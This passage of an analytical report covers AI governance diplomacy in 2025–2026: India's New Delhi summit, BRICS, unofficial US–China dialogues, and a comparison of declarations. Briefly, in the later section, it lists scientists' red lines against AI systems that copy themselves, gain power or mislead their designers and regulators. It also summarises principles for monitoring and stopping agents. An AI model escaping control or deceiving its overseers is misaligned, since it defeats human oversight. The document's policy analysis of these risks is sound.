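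## Case record: India and the 2026 summit

Like Britain, India is not neutral between the United States and China. Indian and Chinese soldiers died on the two countries' disputed border in 2020, and India's technology industry relies heavily on American customers, chips and investment. The United States and China still both sent officials to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and endorsed its declaration, the first text from one of these summits that both had endorsed since Bletchley Park.

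### Non-alignment and what replaced it

Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister from 1947 to 1964, kept India out of both Cold War alliances but never promised to stay neutral in their disputes. Unlike Swiss neutrality, which has legal force, non-alignment was only a policy, so Indian governments could decide each question as it came up. Both blocs sometimes found this useful. After the Korean armistice of 1953, India chaired the commission in charge of prisoners who refused to go home, and Indian troops guarded them. In 1962 India was one of the eight non-aligned members of the disarmament committee in Geneva.

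India relaxed the policy when its security was at stake. China defeated India in a border war in autumn 1962, and Nehru asked the United States for military help. In 1971, as war with Pakistan approached, Indira Gandhi signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union.

Indian diplomats now talk more often of strategic autonomy, which in practice means working with several powers at once. In 2020, foreign minister Subrahmanyam Jaishankar wrote that the task was to engage America, manage China, cultivate Europe and reassure Russia. India belongs to the Quad, a security grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia, and also to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

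Indian scholars disagree about how closely India should align with the United States. *Nonalignment 2.0*, a 2012 report by Sunil Khilnani, Srinath Raghavan and others, argued that India would do better as America's friend than as its ally. C. Raja Mohan has long argued for a closer partnership, largely because of China's power. Each view could draw support from February 2026, when India got the United States and China to endorse the same text and also joined Pax Silica.

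India's relations with the United States and China have changed quickly. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after the 2020 border clash with China. By August 2025, the United States had imposed 50% tariffs on Indian goods, and that month Prime Minister Narendra Modi went to China for a regional summit.

Kydd's suggestion about a mediator that sides with different parties on different issues fits India fairly well. India shares Washington's worries about Chinese technology and Beijing's demand that developing countries get more say in world affairs.

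### Who came to New Delhi

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's information technology ministry, confirmed the invitation to China in late 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (2025). When China accepted, India's consul general in Shanghai, Pratik Mathur, called this a sign of "growing positive momentum" between India and China, NDTV reported in *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*. Neither official presented the invitation as a way to bring Beijing and Washington together.

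Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, led the American delegation. It included Jacob Helberg and William Kimmitt, under secretaries at the State and Commerce departments, and Sergio Gor, the ambassador to India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation, which included foreign ministry officials, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University.

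Both governments had sent more senior people to Paris a year earlier, when Vice-President Vance spoke for the United States and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing for China. Chen held the same rank as the official China had sent to Bletchley Park, so India drew no more senior a Chinese official than Britain, an American ally, had. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes a smaller Chinese delegation than in Paris, with fewer speeches and announcements, and suggests that the Chinese New Year holiday, which fell on the summit's second day, may be one reason.

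The summit was far larger than its predecessors. India let in 300,000 people, which Krishnan described as a deliberate effort to democratise the event, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). More than 20 heads of state attended, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind.

The two delegations mostly addressed the other countries in the hall, not each other. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) offered these countries American chips, models and data centres under their own control, with new loans and volunteer technicians to help poorer states. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told them. Chen promoted Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and promised support for AI development in the Global South. Neither the White House nor I-AIIG mentions a meeting between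 the two delegations.

### Seven working groups and a text settled early

Before the summit, seven working groups prepared its results. The organisers called the seven themes "chakras".

| Working group | Main result |
|---|---|
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge and methods |
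| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, tests and good practice |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on wider access to AI |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |

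Singapore and Canada chaired the science group jointly with India, according to MDDI. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University was the Chinese expert in the group on resilience and efficiency. According to I-AIIG, Liang took part in several rounds of consultation and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents.

Governments had practically finished the declaration before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that went to European officials on 10 February, differs from the final text in little more than grammar and spelling. The remaining task was to collect endorsements. "We are just trying to maximize the number," India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on 20 February, hoping for more than 80 countries. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported then that the United States would apparently not be among them,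 but the United States had endorsed the declaration by the next day.

The wording helps to explain why. In the official text from the AI Impact Summit (2026), the word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the endorsers mostly "recognize" or "take note of" the working groups' results. The words "governance", "risk" and "safety" do not appear, nor do "sustainable" and "inclusive", which American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. China had more reason to be disappointed, since Chen had called for global governance and for carrying out a UN resolution, and the text mentions neither. China endorsed it anyway, perhaps because a text about access to AI matched its promises to developing countries.

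India therefore hosted the summit and also proposed a text that both rivals could accept, as the neutral states did in the Helsinki process. But the Helsinki diplomats had to find wording on subjects that divided the two alliances, while the New Delhi drafters left such subjects out. Brookings sees the American endorsement as a possible sign that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation. The endorsement is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the declaration required nothing of anyone.

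### Who endorsed the declaration

News reports gave different totals for the declaration's endorsers because countries kept joining. On 21 February it had 88 endorsers, 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. The 91 endorsers were then 89 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

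The official list includes Bangladesh but not the last two, and Pakistan is also absent. Russia and Ukraine are both on it, as are Iran and Israel. So are all the G7 countries, including Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris.

Only 12 of Africa's 54 states endorsed the declaration, compared with all 27 members of the European Union. South Africa and Nigeria did not endorse it. In July, China's new AI organisation in Shanghai attracted at least ten African states, although membership involves more commitment than endorsing a non-binding declaration.

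### AI safety at the edge of the programme

Safety had been the main subject at Bletchley Park, but the New Delhi declaration covered it in part of one short section on secure and trusted AI. IAPS points out that the endorsers did not mention frontier AI (the most advanced models), even though Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away.

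AI companies also promised less than before. At the Seoul summit in 2024, they had promised to set limits on intolerable risks and not to release models whose risks they could not keep below those limits. In New Delhi, they agreed to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. But the stronger Seoul promises did not necessarily have more effect, since several of the companies never published the safety plans they had pledged there.

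There was more discussion of safety outside the official negotiations. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest *International AI Safety Report*. AI Safety Connect, a non-profit that organises meetings alongside the summits, held a day of panels and several closed discussions. The Brookings Institution co-hosted one of the group's side events, a dialogue on frontier AI safety, and Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua University took part. This allowed a small amount of contact between American and Chinese experts, though India contributed mainly by hosting the summit that had brought them to the city.

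Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records another session, at which Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, argued that developers should occasionally slow down or pause to test their systems. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described a new network on AI safety in South-East Asia and said he wanted it to outlast the governments that had set it up. He also warned that standards without enforcement would be strong only on paper. The investor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for a slowdown in the race to superintelligence. No American, Chinese or Indian official sat on the panel, so the governments with the most influence over the summit heard these arguments indirectly, if at all.

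### A bridge between North and South

India presented itself as a bridge because it was the first country from the Global South to host one of these summits. Most of the summit's working groups dealt with what poorer countries lack, such as computing power, skills and tools in their own languages. Two Indian think tanks, the Observer Research Foundation and Carnegie India, held a side event that brought Indian AI specialists together with funders and representatives from Africa and Asia.

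India's claim to bridge North and South is therefore stronger than any claim to bridge East and West, which Indian officials hardly made. It still has limits, because few African governments endorsed the declaration and the most concrete help offered to poorer countries came directly from the United States, through its own agencies and a planned fund at the World Bank. India gave the Americans an audience, but poorer countries could apply for American loans without India's help.

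India also competes with the two leading powers, which makes it a different kind of host from Singapore. The government used the summit to launch Indian AI models and announced pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure. According to IAPS, Chinese commentators doubted that India could compete, citing its energy supply and shortage of top specialists. An Indian university strengthened their argument when it presented a Chinese company's robotic dog as its own.

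Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, told NBC News that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*). That position may appeal to other countries that want their own AI industries, but it gives the United States and China no obvious reason to confide in India about how to make their competition safer.

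### AI under India's BRICS chairmanship

India also chaired BRICS in 2026, for the fourth time. In May, the group's foreign ministers met in New Delhi and called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. In September, BRICS leaders recognised in a joint declaration that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, according to Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). At their previous summit, in Brazil, they had gone further by adopting a separate statement on the global governance of AI, as their BRICS (2025) declaration records.

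Dash (2026) reported in *BRICS Summit 2026* that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin attended the September summit in person. Xi's attendance was not assured, since he had skipped the previous year's BRICS summit in Brazil. Seven months before the New Delhi summit, China had sent a vice-minister to a meeting in the same city that included the Americans, who were not at the September summit. BRICS summits are meant for national leaders, which partly explains the difference in rank. Xi was due at the White House eleven days after the summit, but there is no public sign that India helped prepare those talks.

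Modi warned the BRICS leaders about the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals", a phrase that could apply equally to American chip controls and Chinese limits on mineral exports. Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reports that India also got Iran and the United Arab Emirates to accept the same declaration despite their differences over the conflict in West Asia. Because the two governments disagreed openly, the BRICS declaration is better evidence of India's skill at bridging than the AI declaration.

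### The next hosts

No treaty or permanent secretariat decides who hosts the AI summits. Switzerland prepared its plans with India, offered in January 2026 to hold the next summit, and left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting, according to the Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced on 19 February that Geneva would host in 2027. The United Arab Emirates is a partner for the Geneva summit and will host in 2028.

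In New Delhi, Parmelin urged smaller nations to "organise" so that the technological future would not lie "in a few hands of big powers", as BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported. He gave the example of Apertus, a Swiss-led AI project, according to Reuters' *Swiss president calls for strong AI governance at India AI Summit* (2026). Tallinn similarly argued at the safety session that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries, and could press for rules if it wanted them enough.

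Washington and Beijing might reasonably see a host that organises smaller states as a third party with demands of its own, rather than as a go-between. Kratsios's offer also gives each smaller state a reason to make a separate deal with the United States instead of joining a common front.

Swiss officials have kept both aims. Katharina Frey of the foreign ministry said the name "Geneva AI Summit" reflected Swiss neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). In February, the government also promised to highlight international law and fundamental rights. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications did not mention either in the aims it announced in August, which should suit the US government.

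The United Arab Emirates resembles India more than Switzerland. It belongs to BRICS, and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi led a delegation to the September summit. In June, it had agreed at a Pax Silica meeting in Washington to deepen its AI cooperation with the United States (Gulf News, *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit*, 2026).

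## Participants' accounts: unofficial US–China dialogues on AI

While governments took turns hosting summits, private organisations ran smaller meetings between American and Chinese experts, usually behind closed doors. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 such Track 2 series between China and the West. Most public knowledge of these talks comes from people who organised, attended or paid for them. Their accounts are a good source on how the meetings work, but less reliable on whether the meetings changed anything.

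### Where the dialogues meet

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. That July, CISS held a session on AI at a forum in Beijing. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, recalls in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that Brookings then asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, about starting talks. The two teams first met in October and had held 11 rounds by January 2025. They met in third countries, or online during the pandemic.

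Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which appeared shortly before the official talks of May 2024, describes these third countries as neutral, which seems to have meant only that they were neither the United States nor China. The ninth round took place in Munich, in a NATO country, and the organisers planned to hold the twelfth on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference. Munich was convenient because many security experts and officials were going there anyway.

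None of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) has taken place in a neutral country. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started the series in October 2023 (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). They first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. In 2024 they met in Beijing, where Yao and Zhang work, and in Venice, where they partnered with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank.

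IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* dates the Shanghai round to 22–25 July 2025. China's World AI Conference opened in the same city the next day, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The fifth round, co-hosted by an Oxford University institute, met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

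Local partners and nearby events explain these choices better than neutrality does. The organisers knew the case for neutral ground. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) recommended a fairly neutral location, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote it, helped to develop the first IDAIS meeting and now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series.

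The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) is a private mediation body based in Geneva. It spent two years consulting Chinese, American and other experts, in person and online, on a draft code of conduct for military systems that use AI. As well as convening the experts, HD worked with both sides towards a text that would limit weapons. HD and CISS also held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025.

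HD has worked in China since 2008, which may matter more to its Chinese partners than its base in Geneva. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the four meetings, does not name the participants or the cities where they met.

### How a session runs

Organisers want people who know the subject and have access to a government but aren't part of it. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in the Brookings dialogue, had been under secretary of defense for policy. Tsinghua drew on a pool of more than 20 experts, who also met among themselves between rounds.

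Brookings and Tsinghua kept their talks bilateral. Chris Meserole, who helped start them, argued that rules on nuclear weapons had begun between the two Cold War superpowers and then spread. Guest and colleagues instead favour inviting people from other countries, so that participants are less likely to see the meeting as a contest between the United States and China. IDAIS and HD both invited people from other countries.

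Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams were stricter and published nothing for the first few years. Members of both teams later published papers, as Sisson did in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones explained how AI systems fail. If each side believes that the other doesn't understand the dangers and will skip safeguards, each has a reason to skip them too. A memo that describes those dangers accurately makes this belief harder to hold.

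The two delegations also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which players could not tell whether China or the United States had caused an accident. When the delegations met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. The delegations took turns choosing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

The separate series that met in Thailand in May 2024 used imaginary countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land. In one exercise, described in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), one country's weapon kills the other's pilot because of a faulty algorithm. The players realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country that owned the weapon had already been open about its safety standards and testing. A former senior American official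 said this persuaded the Chinese participants to go beyond general principles. Other sessions went less well. A Chinese official once suggested a 75% safety level and said, perhaps as a joke, that a failure would mean one dead American.

Language caused more trouble than the organisers expected. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in the Thailand series, found that the two sides had been talking past each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. Brookings and Tsinghua published a glossary in August 2024. They compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published instead of negotiating shared ones.

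Participants value the time outside the formal sessions. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, based on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers, reports that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the meeting room and speak more frankly over drinks. Founders Pledge, a charity that has helped fund several of these dialogues, says a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000.

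Both sides generally brief their governments afterwards. The American team in the Thailand series met Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to see them again on its return. One member assumed every meeting included somebody collecting intelligence, and welcomed this as a faster way to get a message to Beijing. Officials can also ask participants to float an idea and see how the other side reacts.

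### Did unofficial talks prepare the nuclear statement?

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before. Some participants in unofficial talks have suggested that their discussions helped make the statement possible.

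| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue begins |
| October 2022 | The US Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI |
| Spring 2024 | Brookings announces that its dialogue has reached a shared understanding on human control of nuclear use |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva, and unofficial experts meet in Thailand |
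| August 2024 | Brookings and Tsinghua publish their glossary |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi make their statement in Lima |

Kahl said the dialogue had revealed this area of agreement and that the team was proud when the presidents endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and said the progress on human control "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is very unlikely, because by Jake Sullivan's account the governments had been negotiating the statement since 2023. The first six terms the teams discussed included autonomy and lethality, but none was specifically about nuclear weapons.

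An anonymous participant in the Thailand series said that without Track 2 talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023. Officials needed to become comfortable with a complicated subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. This is plausible, but by then ChatGPT had also made AI something few governments could ignore.

The best evidence that the Brookings dialogue contributed to the Lima agreement is that its members announced their shared understanding at least six months earlier, so they did not invent the connection afterwards. The official meeting in Geneva is not an obvious alternative origin, because RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree nuclear weapons must remain* reports that officials there did not discuss decisions about nuclear weapons. However, the White House's account of the Lima meeting mentions the official dialogue on AI but not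 the unofficial ones.

The American government had favored limits on AI in nuclear command since 2022, and by November 2023 it wanted to discuss them with China, according to an expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Experts in the article already considered the subject an ideal candidate for agreement, reasoning that nobody wants AI to control nuclear weapons.

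China's agreement to say so needs explaining, because it had resisted any nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that each government already favoured human control for its own reasons and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Brookings published their essay, so it has not imposed a single flattering account. But the essay cites no Chinese document to show what Beijing's policy had been. Sullivan's explanation, that China wanted to distinguish itself from Russia, doesn't require an unofficial dialogue either.

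Proof of influence would probably have to come from Chinese files or from officials who took no part in the dialogue. For example, a foreign ministry memo might cite the experts' discussions as a reason to accept the American proposal. Distinctive wording shared by the two texts could also be evidence, but there is little of it. Brookings wrote that humans must "maintain control over and be responsible for the final decision". The presidents' version is similar but leaves out responsibility, and any diplomat could have written it without seeing the earlier text. The dialogue may well have made Chinese advisers more comfortable with the idea of human control, but there is no public evidence that the presidents' statement depended on the dialogue.

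Founders Pledge has somewhat better evidence that unofficial dialogues can carry urgent warnings between governments. In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former Defense Department policymaker recalled that Chinese officials conveyed this fear through unofficial dialogues. It reached the Pentagon's leaders, who called their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. The policymaker was on the side that received the warning and described each step in how it was passed on. This is still one anonymous recollection, and it does not show that a dialogue can change a government's policy.

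### Who takes part, and for whom they speak

The same people often attend round after round. The page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the statements from the first three rounds, and all four founders were in London for the fifth. The members of a small group may come to agree with each other without persuading anyone else. Guest and colleagues accept that turnover would create more contacts, but think repeated meetings create stronger ones. Meserole's experience supports their view. When the pandemic forced the Brookings dialogue online, it relied on relationships formed at earlier in-person meetings. New people also join, such as Dong Ting of CISS, who entered in 2023 through the group that worked on the glossary.

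A more serious objection is that Chinese participants are not independent. They attend only with the Communist Party's permission, according to Founders Pledge, and CISS does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. Americans therefore can't easily tell a personal opinion from an official line or deliberate disinformation. Organisers try to manage this by questioning their own side's participants after each round and checking claims against other sources.

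Ties to the state also make influence possible. Founders Pledge cites the historian Matthew Evangelista, who found that Soviet reformers with access to the leadership could push through foreign ideas they had encountered in Pugwash. In China, senior scientists' participation in international forums such as the Bletchley Park summit helped legitimise AI safety as a possible policy priority, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

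Chinese participants sometimes disagree with each other in public, at least on subjects that are safer to disagree about than Chinese nuclear policy. Lu Chuanying of CISS told the Brookings panel that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believed they would.

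In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says that an official dialogue matters because it shows that China's leaders have given their approval. Unofficial participants can report ideas to Beijing but can't supply that approval.

Western participants are freer than their Chinese counterparts to say what they think, but may have little influence over the companies that build advanced AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit from More Stakeholders* (2024) criticised Track 2 talks for inviting mostly foreign policy and military professionals and very few people from industry. IDAIS has more technical expertise, but a professor who signs its statements cannot commit OpenAI or Google to anything. Schneider acknowledged that nobody in the Brookings dialogue could speak for either country's military.

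Inviting more laboratory staff would also carry risks. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that discussions could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or reveal what a country's systems can do. As a more modest remedy, Guest and colleagues suggest telling participants from the start how much influence the others have. Otherwise, a company that ignores a position its employee took at a dialogue may seem to have broken a promise. Some participants later gain influence, as Meserole did by becoming head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded.

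In a conversation published by Brookings about its dialogue in Geneva in 2026, R. David Edelman said that such talks cannot claim better access than official diplomacy and should instead contribute better ideas. Edelman argued that officials have no time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of each problem. This is a sensible defence of the work, but the influence of ideas is hard to trace, because a busy official may use one without remembering where it came from.

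### Why participants' accounts overstate success

Organisers have a personal stake in their dialogues and need results to show their funders, and confidentiality makes their claims difficult to check. Dialogues that collapse are also less likely to hold public events about their achievements, so the available accounts come disproportionately from dialogues that lasted.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether these dialogues influenced governments. In spring 2024, Brookings listed several shared understandings, including that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The US and Chinese presidents endorsed the nuclear rule that November and, by Scott Bessent's account, agreed on something like human oversight two years later. Participants can truthfully say that both ideas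 appeared in their dialogue first. But when a group endorses several sensible ideas, governments will adopt some of them even if no official listens to the group.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, offers a rare comparison between participants and people with less at stake. Kimmel asked six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety, and seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic on almost every topic.

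Thirteen people, mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, are too few for firm conclusions. They were also asked what future talks could achieve, not what past dialogues had achieved. Optimists may be more likely to join a dialogue, and years of failed negotiations may have made the officials too pessimistic. Still, the difference is a reason to discount participants' judgments somewhat when nobody else confirms them.

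Founders Pledge, the charity that conducted the interviews, makes some allowance for these problems. It acknowledges that self-promotion makes some historical claims hard to evaluate, and that selection effects weaken the statistical evidence for combining official and unofficial talks. It also declines to credit Pugwash with the American opening to China, although Henry Kissinger learned through Pugwash contacts in 1967 that Moscow feared such an opening. Kissinger might have seen the opportunity anyway. But Founders Pledge aimed to explain how dialogues could work rather than measure how often they do. To measure that, researchers would need to interview the officials who received the briefings, include dialogues that produced nothing, and check both against government records.

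## Comparison of texts: technical agendas and governance questions

Participants' memories of what a dialogue achieved are hard to check, but anyone can read the texts the meetings produced. The declarations that governments signed require very little of them. Scientists who met privately asked for much more, including limits on what AI systems should be able to do, but had no power to impose any of it. In Singapore, scientists, officials and company staff agreed on a list of research problems. The second edition of that list covers more governance than its stated scope suggests.

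### Declarations, demands and research lists

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, recognised that AI might cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on research and on assessing and reducing risks, according to China Daily. The summit's most lasting result is a series of scientific reviews that the participating countries commissioned. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) worked with more than 100 experts on the latest review, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser.

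The Paris statement of February 2025 moved away from catastrophic risk. About 60 countries agreed on aims such as wider access to AI, sustainability and better outcomes for workers, with safety as one item among several. China signed it, but Britain and the United States did not.

The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began with general warnings and then became more specific. In Beijing in March 2024 they listed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also calls for access to global markets to depend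 on whether a country's AI rules have passed an international audit, and for developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Six months later, in Venice, the group turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) describes an international body that would bring together national safety authorities. Developers of the most capable models would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument that their design is safe. The signatories also wanted new funds for verification research, so that governments could eventually check each other's claims.

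The Shanghai statement of July 2025 again called for red lines, and also for research on systems that are safe by design, as Concordia AI reported. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* shows that the group's scientists had already warned at Ditchley Park in 2023 that AI might escape human control, and had asked governments to prevent the worst outcomes. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* leaves out this earlier work when it describes the Shanghai statement as the first global call to keep AI under human control.

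By April 2026, in London, the group had narrowed its subject to terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The English text, published by Tsinghua AIR, gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested before release. They want a "legal compact" on this because they do not think voluntary promises are enough.

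| Text | Who agreed | Main topics | Commitments or requests | Red lines | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists | Misuse, loss of control | Asks for an international coordination process | Called for, but not listed | Beijing dialogue |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Risks of the most advanced AI | Non-binding promise to cooperate on research and risk assessment | None | International AI Safety Report, later summits |
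| Beijing, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | Catastrophic risks | Asks for model registration and a third of research budgets | Five | Venice dialogue |
| Venice, September 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | Emergencies, verification | Asks for an international body, safety cases and research funds | Beijing list, plus early-warning thresholds | Shanghai dialogue |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | Access, work, sustainability | Non-binding shared aims | None | New Delhi summit |
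| Singapore, April 2025 | Scientists, company staff and officials, as individuals | Technical safety research | Lists research priorities | A subject for research | Revised in 2026 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Chinese and Western scientists | Human control | Asks for safe-by-design research | Called for | London dialogue |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and two international bodies | Access, skills, growth | Voluntary initiatives | None | Geneva summit, planned for 2027 |
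| London, April 2026 | Chinese and Western scientists | Cyber and biological misuse | Asks for a legal compact on testing | Cyber thresholds, still to be set | No compact so far |
| Singapore, May 2026 | Scientists, company staff and officials | Technical research, AI agents | Lists research priorities and ten principles for agents | A subject for research | Singapore's own proposals that autumn |

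The London statement no longer mentions market access or a fixed share of research budgets. It calls on leading countries to build their own capacity to test models, which requires less trust than an international audit. It also focuses on a danger both governments already fear. A month later, Scott Bessent wanted the official talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from the people who pose that danger. The scientists may have influenced him, but the release of Mythos that spring could easily have led him and the scientists to the subject independently.

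### Policy returns to the Singapore text

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) divides technical research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It excludes policy research and covers societal resilience to AI-related shocks only at the end of the part on control. The 2026 edition also excludes policy research but makes societal resilience a fourth area, on the grounds that growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention is not enough.

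Much of this new area is hard to separate from policy. It includes proposals for suppliers around the world to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for operators of critical infrastructure to fix software flaws faster, and for companies and governments to share reports of serious incidents. Scientists can design such systems, but others have to pay for them or require their use.

A new note near the front sorts the research priorities into seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, mental health and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The note is meant to inform funding, technical standards and international coordination. The contributors make a policy judgement about AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. They judge that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common safeguards.

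The 2026 text also has a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. An agent should have only the access its task needs, an identity that others can check, and a record of its actions. Before release, developers should evaluate it, test it against attackers, and study how it behaves alongside other agents. Once it is running, operators should be able to notice when its behaviour drifts, follow its reasoning, and stop the agent. A person should review high-stakes actions.

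For each principle, the companion report compares rules and guidance from several governments. On record-keeping, for example, EU law requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and a Chinese standards committee tells operators to keep activity logs. On access, a Chinese ministry advises against giving agents administrator rights, and Singapore's framework limits the tools an agent can use. The contributors hope that finding such similarities will support mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's safety checks. Regulators and trade officials also negotiate mutual recognition.

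The comparison probably makes the countries look more alike than they are. It puts binding European law next to Chinese and Singaporean recommendations, and similar wording can hide large differences in enforcement. The contributors call their findings exploratory. Singapore benefits from the format, since IMDA organised the meeting and wrote one of the frameworks that appear beside European, American and Chinese ones.

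### Which safety research rivals can share

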